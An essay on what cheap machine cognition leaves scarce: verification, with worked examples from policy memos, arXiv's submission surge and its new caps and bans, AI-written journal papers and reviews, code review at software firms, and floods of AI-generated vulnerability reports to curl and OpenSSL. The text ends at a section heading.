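# Preparing institutions and expertise for abundant machine cognition

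## What cheap machine cognition means and what it leaves scarce

Cognitive labour is work that people do by thinking, such as reading, writing, analysing, programming, planning and advising. For most of history only people could supply it, so it cost about as much as an educated person's time, and courts, journals and government departments developed around that price. AI systems now do a good deal of this work for a small fraction of the money. Cognition is abundant when machines supply cognitive labour in large amounts at low cost. A few fields have already begun to experience this, and others expect to. One of these is AI safety, the research, testing and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI. People in AI safety now have to ask which of their tasks are still worth doing themselves, and what they should have ready before machines take over the rest.

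Suppose a city government wants a policy memo on whether to cap rents and allots a week, or 40 working hours, to it. An analyst spends 32 hours finding and reading studies, running figures and drafting. A senior colleague spends the other eight on verification, which means checking that a result is correct, as distinct from producing it. She traces the numbers back to their sources, calls the department that would have to enforce the cap, and signs the memo. The analyst's 32 hours of work could instead go to an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Whereas a chatbot answers one question at a time, the agent searches, opens the studies, runs the figures, searches again where there is a gap, and writes a draft. It might finish before lunch, but the colleague would still need eight hours to verify the draft.

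The week it took to write a memo also discouraged idle requests, though nobody had planned it that way, and whoever received a memo could assume that somebody had thought the question worth the time. Friction is the effort that a submission or request used to require from its sender. It kept numbers down and signalled seriousness, and machine drafting removes it.

### How long a task, and at what price

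METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a common measure of agents' abilities in its regularly updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on most of its hundred-odd tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR estimates this at about 2 hours 17 minutes for an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, that agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

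In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revised figures of January 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

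Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a memo that determines people's rents. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), by February agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR warns against reading a time horizon as hours of office work. Its tasks are self-contained and software can score them, and its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when METR scores the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The memo is a messier task because it isn't self-contained, depends on knowledge of the project, and has to be judged as a whole.

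The Remote Labor Index is an attempt to measure messier work. Human evaluators compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the index's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Many of the projects involve 3D design, video or audio, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well AI writes memos, but the increase is harder to dismiss.

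Price changes are harder to measure because they depend on what one holds fixed. Companies sell access to models by the token, which is a few letters or a short word. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2026 scored 51 on a common capability index, and about four months later the company sold a smaller model with the same score at about one-thirteenth of the price per token.

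Cases like that overstate the average fall in price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). Existing models hardly changed in price, and the fall came from new models that did more for similar money. It came in steps, and the capability-adjusted price did not fall at all over the first seven months of 2026.

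The measured fall in price is far steeper when one follows only the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Using that method, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Epoch's Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also counts the tokens each model uses, which gives the cost of an answer. It puts the fall at 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. In early 2025, getting roughly 81% right on a test of doctoral-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

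Few buyers will see savings on that scale. The estimate assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest model, and developers may train models for the tests Epoch AI uses. Epoch has also cautioned that the small models behind such price falls do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that the cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

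Many people suspect that the price of a completed task falls more slowly than the price of a token. Newer models often write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so if tokens become ten times cheaper and a model uses four times as many, the task becomes only 2.5 times cheaper. The slower fall is a reasonable guess for now, but the evidence for it is weak. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, in August 2026, reported that reasoning models had left buyers' prices stagnant despite cheaper tokens. Zhu withdrew the per-task result in the November revision. The token counts all came from one measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to earlier months, and the resulting estimates could not distinguish a rise from a fall. They also covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's 13-fold figure.

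A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that companies spend more per task because they give models longer tasks. It estimates that a task at a model's 50% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time, costs roughly 3% of what a human would charge, and that this share has not grown. At that rate, the 32 hours of drafting cost about as much as one hour of the analyst's time. But at 50% reliability, someone still has to check which drafts are good.

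### The step that stays slow

Suppose the agent does the analyst's 32 hours of work twenty times faster. A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed or output of a whole process once the other steps are fast, and a short formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, gives its effect. Let the whole process take one unit of time, and let s be the share of it that becomes k times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − s. The accelerated part shrinks to s/k. Divide the old total by the new one:

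speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

For the memo, s is 0.8 and k is 20. The new total is 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24, so the memo takes 9.6 hours of work instead of 40, a speed-up of about 4.2. An infinitely fast agent would cut the second term to zero and leave 0.2, for a speed-up of exactly 5, saving the office only another 1.6 hours.

Checking used to take a fifth of the time for the job and now takes five-sixths, so faster checking would help more than a faster agent. Doubling the agent's speed again would raise the overall speed-up from 4.2 to 4.5, while halving the checking time would raise it to 7.1.

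The formula holds the checking time fixed at eight hours. That time could shrink if machines help with the checking too, but it could also grow. The senior colleague used to be able to skip some of the studies because she knew the analyst had read them. If she can no longer assume that and needs 16 hours, the speed-up drops to 2.3.

The formula covers only one memo, but the problem is often how many there are. Five analysts writing one memo a week each produced as many as one colleague could check in 40 hours. With agents, the same analysts could draft 125 a week, but she could still check only five. Either a queue forms, as it has at arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review, or people stop checking.

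### Two accounts of what stays scarce

Scholars disagree about which parts of the senior colleague's eight hours of work will stay expensive. *Power and Prediction* (2022), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, divides decisions into prediction and judgment. Prediction means using the information one has to produce information one lacks, such as how many flats landlords would withdraw under a rent cap. Judgment means deciding what the outcomes are worth, such as how much new building the city would give up for lower rents today. AI makes prediction cheaper, so people use more of it, and the judgment they need alongside it becomes more valuable. On this account, the city should keep the people who know its priorities.

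In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, an opinion article from April, Lovén (2026) argues that this view is out of date. A model that ranks job applicants, writes a peer review or certifies a compliance report now produces "competent-looking judgment" at a marginal cost close to zero. The agent's memo, too, has ranked options and a sober paragraph on the trade-offs. For Lovén, this matters more than earlier falls in cost because courts, universities and licensing bodies exist to produce judgment, so cheap judgment competes with them instead of giving them something to organise, as cheap machine power did.

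Lovén names four things that become scarce instead. The first is verified signal, meaning claims that somebody has checked, reproduced or attacked. A polished memo used to be decent evidence of a competent author, but it stops being so once polish takes less work than checking. The second is legitimacy, the social authority to have a judgment count. Lovén treats it as a shared stock that grows when an institution's decisions match reality and shrinks when, for example, a court issues rulings that a machine drafted and nobody examined. The third is provenance, the record of which model, data, prompts and human decisions went into a result. A signature on a memo no longer provides that record. The fourth is integration capacity, a community's tolerance for delegated judgment. Tenants might accept a rent policy that relies on machine analysis to some degree, but stop treating the city's decisions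 as authoritative if the city relies on it too heavily, however good the analysis.

Part of the disagreement is about what "judgment" means. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb mean weighing ends, while Lovén means selecting, ranking and certifying. In the economists' terms, an agent that ranks rent policies could simply be predicting what a sensible official would say, so both accounts could be true. They still differ on where the next pound of the city's budget should go. The economists' account would favour experienced people who decide. Lovén's, which rests on argument and not data, would favour the means of checking, tracing and defending what machines helped to decide.

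The most direct test would give the same machine-written work to two groups of readers, one with ten minutes to review it and one with a full day. If both groups reject it, good judgment is still scarce in the plain sense and the economists are right. If the hurried readers accept it and the careful ones do not, verification is what is scarce. Existing results cover only half of this test. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that led its capability index. This result counts against any claim that acceptable professional work is already abundant. It does not contradict Lovén, who speaks of work that looks competent, because Epoch's staff were judging work they knew well.

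A separate test would let people choose between a human service and a largely automated one with equally good public records. Lovén suggests measures of this kind, including the rate of dissent in the community an institution serves and the share of people who choose a human-only track. If many still choose the human service, tolerance is a real limit that better models will not lift. If the preference fades once the record is public, people lacked only verified signal, and Lovén's fourth scarcity reduces to the first. Integration capacity is the most speculative of the four scarcities. Verified signal looks the most solid, since it depends only on the arithmetic of the bottleneck and the fact that work can look right without being right.

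Changes in pay would also help show which account is right, though more slowly. The economists' account implies a rising premium for people who set goals and make final decisions. Lovén's implies that more of the money will go to auditors, testers and record-keepers, while licensed professionals keep charging for judgment mainly because the law still requires their signature.

Timing matters on either account, because a city can buy a cheaper agent the day it goes on sale but needs years to train an employee who can tell a sound memo from a merely plausible one, or to build the trust that gives her signature its value. For any field that cheap cognition reaches, the questions to ask are therefore what became cheap, what stayed scarce, and what people had prepared in advance.

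## arXiv and academic journals: more papers than people can check

Academic publishing is one of the fields that abundant machine cognition has already reached. Writing up a study used to take a researcher weeks, which kept the number of papers close to what other researchers had time to read. Reading a paper properly still takes about as long as it did then, but in March, Barnett and Spick (2026) reported in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* that AI agents could produce a plausible and entirely new paper in 30 minutes.

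The change is easiest to count at arXiv, which opened in 1991 and holds nearly 3 million papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. arXiv does no peer review, in which other experts read and criticise a paper before a journal accepts it. That comes later, if at all. A volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the field checks that each submission is original research, meets basic scholarly standards and sits in the right category. A paper that raises no concerns usually appears the next day. Before the current surge, Scientific American reported that about 200 moderators covered roughly 150 categories, and that each moderator might deal with up to 30 papers a day.

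arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so doubling took eight years. The next doubling took two. The count for September 2026 was 40,363, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and those papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions. The September 2025 figure was 26,646, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026), so more than two-thirds of the two-year increase came in the second year. The category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold over the two years.

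Counts like these are easy to get wrong. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 1,137 for January 2026, compared with 659 a year earlier. A commenter pointed out that the search might be using the date of each paper's latest revision. By original submission date, the figures were 617 and 544, an increase of 13% rather than 73%. Submissions have still surged, but very unevenly across fields.

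Many of the bad papers are easy to spot. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) recalls an example from Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council, of a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some of them empty. A moderator can reject a paper like that quickly, but someone still has to look at it, and arXiv received about 1,300 submissions a day in September.

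### What arXiv did

arXiv began with the kinds of paper that are easiest to generate. Since autumn 2025 its computer science section has turned away review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them. Such papers used to be rare and good, but The Decoder reported arXiv's complaint that many of the new ones were little more than annotated bibliographies.

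On 21 January 2026 arXiv made it harder for newcomers to submit. First-time authors, who previously needed only an email address from a reputable institution, now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Jones, 2026). In February arXiv began to require an English version of every paper. Physics Today (2026) reported that the availability of free translation software had settled that decision, though arXiv's administrators said the announcement drew record opposition.

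In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors would lose access for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what a language model wrote for them. This evidence would include references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). A moderator flags the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal. According to ETV Bharat (2026), after the year is up, banned authors can post only papers that a recognised peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted.

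The evidence has to be blatant because the penalty is heavy. An author who checks the references and deletes the chatbot's remarks will escape the ban, however empty the paper is. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, objected in ScienceAlert (2026) that the ban falls on every listed author. Some papers have hundreds of authors, who trust each other with work outside their own specialties. He also pointed out that arXiv doesn't ban anyone for poor evidence or illogical arguments.

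The cap came on 1 October and applies to every submitter in every category. A submitter may send in two new papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at once. The Insider (2026) sets out how arXiv counts them:

- Rejected papers use up the allowance, because moderators spend time on them too.
- Papers removed before publication don't use it up, and a paper still waiting from last month doesn't reduce this month's two.
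- A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it.

Revisions fall outside the cap, though after a paper's fifth version arXiv accepts only one a week.

Moderators could already restrain unusually prolific submitters at their discretion. Boboris explains that this worked because there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and only a few went well above it. With AI, nobody knows where that limit is, so arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out new norms and improves its moderation tools. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Dietterich, by then chair of the editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv also reports increases in very narrow papers, dense AI-written papers, and "salami" papers, which split one study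 into several articles.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the spare time of volunteers. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. Cutts (2026) defends a slower pace in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, which starts from Slowly, a pen-pal app that delays letters longer the further they have to travel.

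The blogger telescoper (2026) raised the more practical problem that large collaborations can take turns uploading, so five co-authors can post ten papers a month between them. Because the cap ignores co-authors, a group that wants to flood arXiv now has a reason to add names. The ban, however, punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong.

In October arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record and 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth over the previous year had averaged about 3.5% a month, so the cap had no visible effect on the total. One month is limited evidence, and nobody knows how many submissions October would have brought without the cap. The cap may still have spared moderators some of their worst cases, since a few authors can take up a lot of a moderator's time while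 adding little to the total. But if so, most of the growth comes from people who submit once or twice a month, and a limit of two doesn't affect them.

### What editors found when they looked at quality

arXiv's totals measure volume only. The best evidence on quality comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, whose editors analysed 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Cohen, in *AI is flooding peer review, and editors say it’s making science harder*, gives a detailed account of what they found.

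Submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The editors ran the texts through Pangram, an AI detector that scores each text from 0 to 1. By February 2026 most submissions showed at least some AI writing, and those scoring above 0.7 were the fastest-growing group.

Meanwhile, the readability of submissions fell sharply after late 2022, as measured by Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that gives lower scores to text with long sentences and long words. By January 2026, the writing quality of submissions was 1.28 standard deviations below its level five years earlier. Papers with higher AI scores tended to be less readable, with a moderate correlation of −0.4, and had more jargon and more abstract nouns where a verb would do. But they did better on some measures, with less hedging, less passive voice and more specific detail.

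Since ChatGPT's launch, the journal has invited authors to revise and resubmit 11.9% of papers with AI scores up to 15%, but only 3.2% of papers with scores of 70% and above. Editors therefore handled about eight mostly human-written papers for each one they wanted to see again, and about 31 heavily AI-written ones. To keep up, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60, and some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The screening still works, in that the journal rarely publishes heavily AI-written papers, but it takes about twice as many editors.

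This comparison doesn't show that AI made any particular paper worse. Authors who are in a hurry or have weak results may use AI more, and their papers would have struggled anyway. The detector probably biases the comparison too. Pangram detects machine-like prose, so authors who used AI carefully and rewrote its sentences may well have scored low and improved the low-scoring group's record. The editors warn that no detector is fully reliable on a single text, and they make claims only about patterns across thousands. Errors on single texts matter for policy because, at arXiv's volume, a detector that wrongly flagged one human paper in a hundred could lead to accusations against hundreds of honest authors a month.

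The study also covers only one journal, and much of its AI text probably came from older models that wrote more clumsily. At *Security Studies*, an international relations journal, submissions rose to two or three times the usual number, many of them on computer science or internet security. In *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, hegemon, a former associate editor there, recalls that the editor-in-chief rejected 75% of manuscripts without sending them to reviewers, and that the workload grew only slightly because the bad ones were so obvious. hegemon doubts that this will last. The political scientist Andy Hall had an AI agent replicate and extend one of his old papers, on voting by mail, in about an hour, and the result looked like an ordinary journal article. Editors will not be able to reject papers like that on sight. They will have to decide which of many competent papers address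 a question worth answering, and that takes longer.

Reviewers have started to use AI too. More than 30% of the reviews that *Organization Science* receives as typed text now show detectable AI use, up from almost none before ChatGPT. Those reviews focus more on theory and less on data, and their verdicts fall within a narrower range. Human reviews correlated with the editors' decisions but AI-heavy ones did not, even though the editors didn't know which were which. An editor who gets two AI-written reviews has therefore used up two reviewers and still has to judge the paper largely alone.

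Machine-learning conferences have the same problem. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. In November 2025, Pangram analysed about 75,800 reviews for the next International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's largest meetings, and classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated. The two results can't be used to show a trend, because the first is a share of text and the second a share of reviews. Pangram also sells the detector. Even so, 21% is high given that these reviewers know better than most people what language models get wrong.

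### Friction as a filter

The time it took to write a paper kept academics from submitting weak ones. Suppose an academic would work 500 hours for an invitation to revise a paper at a top journal. A paper with an 11.9% chance of getting that invitation is then worth about 60 hours of work, and one with a 3.2% chance is worth 16. If writing a paper takes 40 hours, the academic writes only the stronger one. Once AI cuts the writing to five hours, both are worth writing and submitting. Editors then receive more weak papers, even though academics are no less honest than before.

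The difficulty of producing a paper also gave readers information. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out that when something is hard to make, its existence is evidence that somebody put time and money into it, and hopefully some expertise. This was always rough evidence, since a researcher writing in a second language had to work far harder than a native speaker to produce a paper of the same quality.

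In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye tested what happened to this kind of evidence when an online freelancing platform introduced a tool that drafted cover letters with AI. Applicants with access to the tool sent letters that matched the job post more closely, and they got more callbacks. But the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 51%, and employers relied more on applicants' work histories instead.

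AI helped the job applicants, while heavy users at *Organization Science* did worse than everyone else. This is probably because employers can't verify enthusiasm, so they judge it by the effort a cover letter seems to have taken. An editor can check a manuscript's claims, and polish doesn't save a weak manuscript once someone does. The cover-letter result is therefore a better guide to what happens when nobody has time to look closely, as is increasingly the case at arXiv. When employers fall back on work history, applicants without any lose one of their few ways to stand out. arXiv's endorsement rule similarly disadvantages newcomers who know no established author.

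Many other institutions relied, without knowing it, on the effort of writing to limit how much people sent them. In an essay that SoylentNews excerpted in February, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. They also list newspapers' letters pages, lawmakers' inboxes and courts. Some institutions stop taking submissions, as *Clarkesworld* did at first, and others respond with AI of their own. Schneier and Sanders call the result an arms race, in which each side keeps adapting the same technology to defeat the other. Detectors are the obvious example, because a determined author can learn to remove anything a detector can recognise.

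### What each remedy costs honest authors

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs an honest author |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | Mass uploads from one account | A third paper waits a month however good it is, and one rejection uses up half the month's allowance |
| One-year ban | Papers that nobody proofread | A co-author's invented reference can shut out everyone on the paper |
| Disclosure rule | Very little, since the dishonest can stay silent | A sentence in the paper, and perhaps a more suspicious reading |
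| AI-assisted review | Invented references and some statistical errors | Time to answer false alarms, and worse feedback if the software replaces the reviewer |

arXiv's disclosure rule asks authors to report any significant use of generative AI, and whoever signs a paper is responsible for all of it, however it came about. The rule is cheap and gives the ban something to stand on, but it punishes candour if readers treat disclosure as a confession. In education research, one critic of undeclared AI use conceded that for about a third of the suspect papers, wanting more readable English was a plausible explanation, according to Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘AI slop’ in education research ‘or lose teacher trust’*. Those authors may have done nothing worse than hire a cheap copy-editor.

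AI-assisted review is the only one of the four measures that speeds up the slow step, checking. The others reduce submissions or impose penalties afterwards. Kovanovic makes the limited suggestion that software confirm each reference exists, pass doubtful ones to a person, and perhaps run a quick check of the statistics. This looks like the best option available because it burdens honest authors very little and saves a moderator from looking up forty titles. These checks can't establish whether the argument is sound. Software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, but nothing comparable exists for a management study, and the AI-heavy reviews at *Organization Science* suggest that letting AI judge the papers as well would probably go badly.

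Hahnel (2026) sees the same pressure at the research repository Figshare, but in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* he argues for labelling papers rather than limiting them. He says more publishing isn't bad just because it overloads infrastructure. Someone who develops a theory over a weekend with a chatbot may be wrong, but so may anyone else. Hahnel wants every contribution to carry a visible record of its status, more reward for replication and correction, and authors to check their work with AI before they ask other people to check it. Such a label would supply what Lovén calls verified signal, but it still depends on someone doing the checking. A repository full of papers labelled "unchecked" mostly shifts that work from moderators to readers.

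### Faults that were there before

Xataka's article also presents the view that AI has only made old problems visible. Well before ChatGPT, the number of papers was growing, reviewers were scarce and nobody could keep up with the literature. The best evidence for this comes from *Organization Science*. Many business schools watch a University of Texas at Dallas ranking that counts faculty papers in 24 journals. The journal's editors found that the schools that had responded most strongly to the ranking in the past increased their submissions after ChatGPT, and that the growth was concentrated in papers with AI scores above 15%. A general rise in productivity from AI would not by itself explain why the extra papers came from these schools. Claudine Gartenberg, one of the editors, who uses AI coding tools all day in her own research, blames the combination of AI and the pressure to publish.

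It is a good argument, but AI still plays a part. The same incentives existed in 2016, when arXiv was partway through a doubling that took eight years, but the labour of writing limited their effect. Wonkhe's *Detection tools won’t save the scholarly record from the AI paper avalanche* recommends that universities stop rewarding quantity in hiring and promotion, which would address the cause the editors identified. Universities would have to do this roughly together, because if only one stopped counting papers, it would fall in the rankings. The change also wouldn't affect Hahnel's weekend theorist, who isn't up for academic promotion.

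## Software: code and bug reports outrun review

Programmers can check machine-written work better than journal editors can. They can run the program to see whether it works, automated tests catch many mistakes within minutes, and software companies can pay code reviewers, whereas arXiv relies on volunteers. So the software industry ought to cope with abundant machine cognition better than academic publishing has.

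Software reaches users in stages. A programmer saves a set of related changes as a commit. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request, which proposes her commits for the shared code and invites colleagues to review them. A reviewer reads the changes, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves them. Merging the pull request then adds the changes to the main copy of the program. Users get them only when the project publishes a release, a numbered version that they can install. One release may contain hundreds of merged pull requests. AI agents can now write the changes, commit them, and open the pull request.

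### Much more code, a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the gains from AI persist through these stages, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for hosting code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed afterwards. They used the earlier year because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private. People also tend to try new tools when they are about to be busy, which could inflate the results, so the economists ran the same comparison on two tools that don't involve AI and found very small effects.

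Developers who had adopted every kind of coding tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits, and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

The economists also tracked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps weren't very good or people need longer to find them, and the data can't show which.

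The bottleneck formula from the memo example could explain the drop from 2.8 to 1.3. If coding was 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times faster, the overall speed-up for releases would be 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or 1.3. With that share, even infinitely fast coding would give only 1.56 times as many releases.

The 36% is very rough. It falls to 24% if coding is measured in lines of code and rises to 38% if it is measured in pull requests. The two results also come from different groups, since the estimate for releases covers only the minority of developers who had published one shortly before they adopted the tool. Many projects release on a fixed schedule, so better tools could put more into each release without raising the count. The formula also assumes that developers spend the hours they save on the remaining steps. Demirer and colleagues instead model human effort at the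 later steps as fixed and estimate how well extra code can substitute for it. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without more human effort, and at one or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of effort. Their estimate therefore means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort, which agrees with the formula's conclusion.

### What happened to review at one company

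GitHub's public records show little of what happens inside a company. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues got access to a mid-sized software company, which they keep anonymous. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months with the help of AI, and the company put no limit on spending for the tools. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

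The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of the increase was due to AI. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use. It seems clear that AI raised output, but not by how much.

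The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and more than tenfold per pull request.

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase.

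Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could read only a fairly fixed amount of code carefully, so when more arrived they approved the rest without close reading.

It isn't clear that the loss of review did any harm. The share of reverts, which programmers make when they find that a change was a mistake, did not rise. Programmers also did not open more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. About half of all pull requests had received silent approval before the surge, so some of the lost review may not have been catching much. But reverts are a crude measure, because they miss flaws that nobody has noticed yet. They also don't show whether a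 second person came to understand the code, which is the other purpose of review. He et al. claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

Open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects at 224 organisations and finds less human review as signs of automation increase. AI-written pull requests were less likely than others to get a human review, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors to offset differences in how much they submitted. At the anonymous company, too, AI-written pull requests were no less likely than others by the same author in the same month to get a human reviewer. This suggests that reviewers skip code because they run out of time, not because a machine wrote it, and that the people who submit the most get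 the least of that time.

One remedy is to use AI for review as well. Nearly all the developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had some experience of this, and 79% used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Only 13% to 23% let it write review comments on its own. Developers who used AI for review still struggled with high volume, and interviews suggest that they turned to AI because of that volume. So far, AI seems to help reviewers read faster but still leaves the decision to them.

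### When the reports turned out to be real

A missed flaw matters most when an attacker could use it. Programmers call such a flaw a vulnerability and its repair a patch. Anyone can report a vulnerability to a project's maintainers, who look after its code, often as volunteers. They then triage the report, which means working out whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. For years curl paid rewards to people who found vulnerabilities, because searching for them by hand was slow. AI let people send in convincing reports without searching at all. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, Stenberg (2026) shows a report of a crash that never happened, in a function that doesn't exist. curl stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026, and by April Stenberg said the junk reports had stopped,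 according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

Good reports then arrived in large numbers, which was worse in some ways. Each takes hours or days to assess, and Stenberg finds the better ones take longer. Many describe a real bug that no attacker could exploit, and several people running the same AI tools often report the same one. Once he has confirmed a vulnerability, the fix is usually quick. By summer, curl's maintainers were so tired that they accepted no security reports in July, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. They started accepting reports again on 3 August.

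It's hard to know how much ending the rewards helped stop the junk reports, because AI models were getting better at finding real bugs over the same months. Curl's problem differs from the one arXiv's moderators and journal editors mostly face. They can often reject a bad paper at a glance, but it takes an expert to assess a polished report about a real bug.

OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, 43 led to an entry in CVE, the public database of vulnerabilities, according to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. The rest each took about as much expert time as those 43, and sometimes more, because showing that nobody can exploit a flaw is often harder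 than showing that somebody can.

Stenberg quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software, of what it costs to scan code with AI and check the results. A scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, and that excludes any fixes. Contrast has reason to make scanning look wasteful, but half an hour is well below the time Stenberg says he spends on a report.

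The CVE database is growing as well. An IBM executive expects about 66,000 new entries in 2026, four times as many as seven years earlier, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. AI accounts for only part of the increase. Entries vary so much in quality that Epoch AI counts only those from 21 well-known organisations in its analysis.

### How many flaws get fixed

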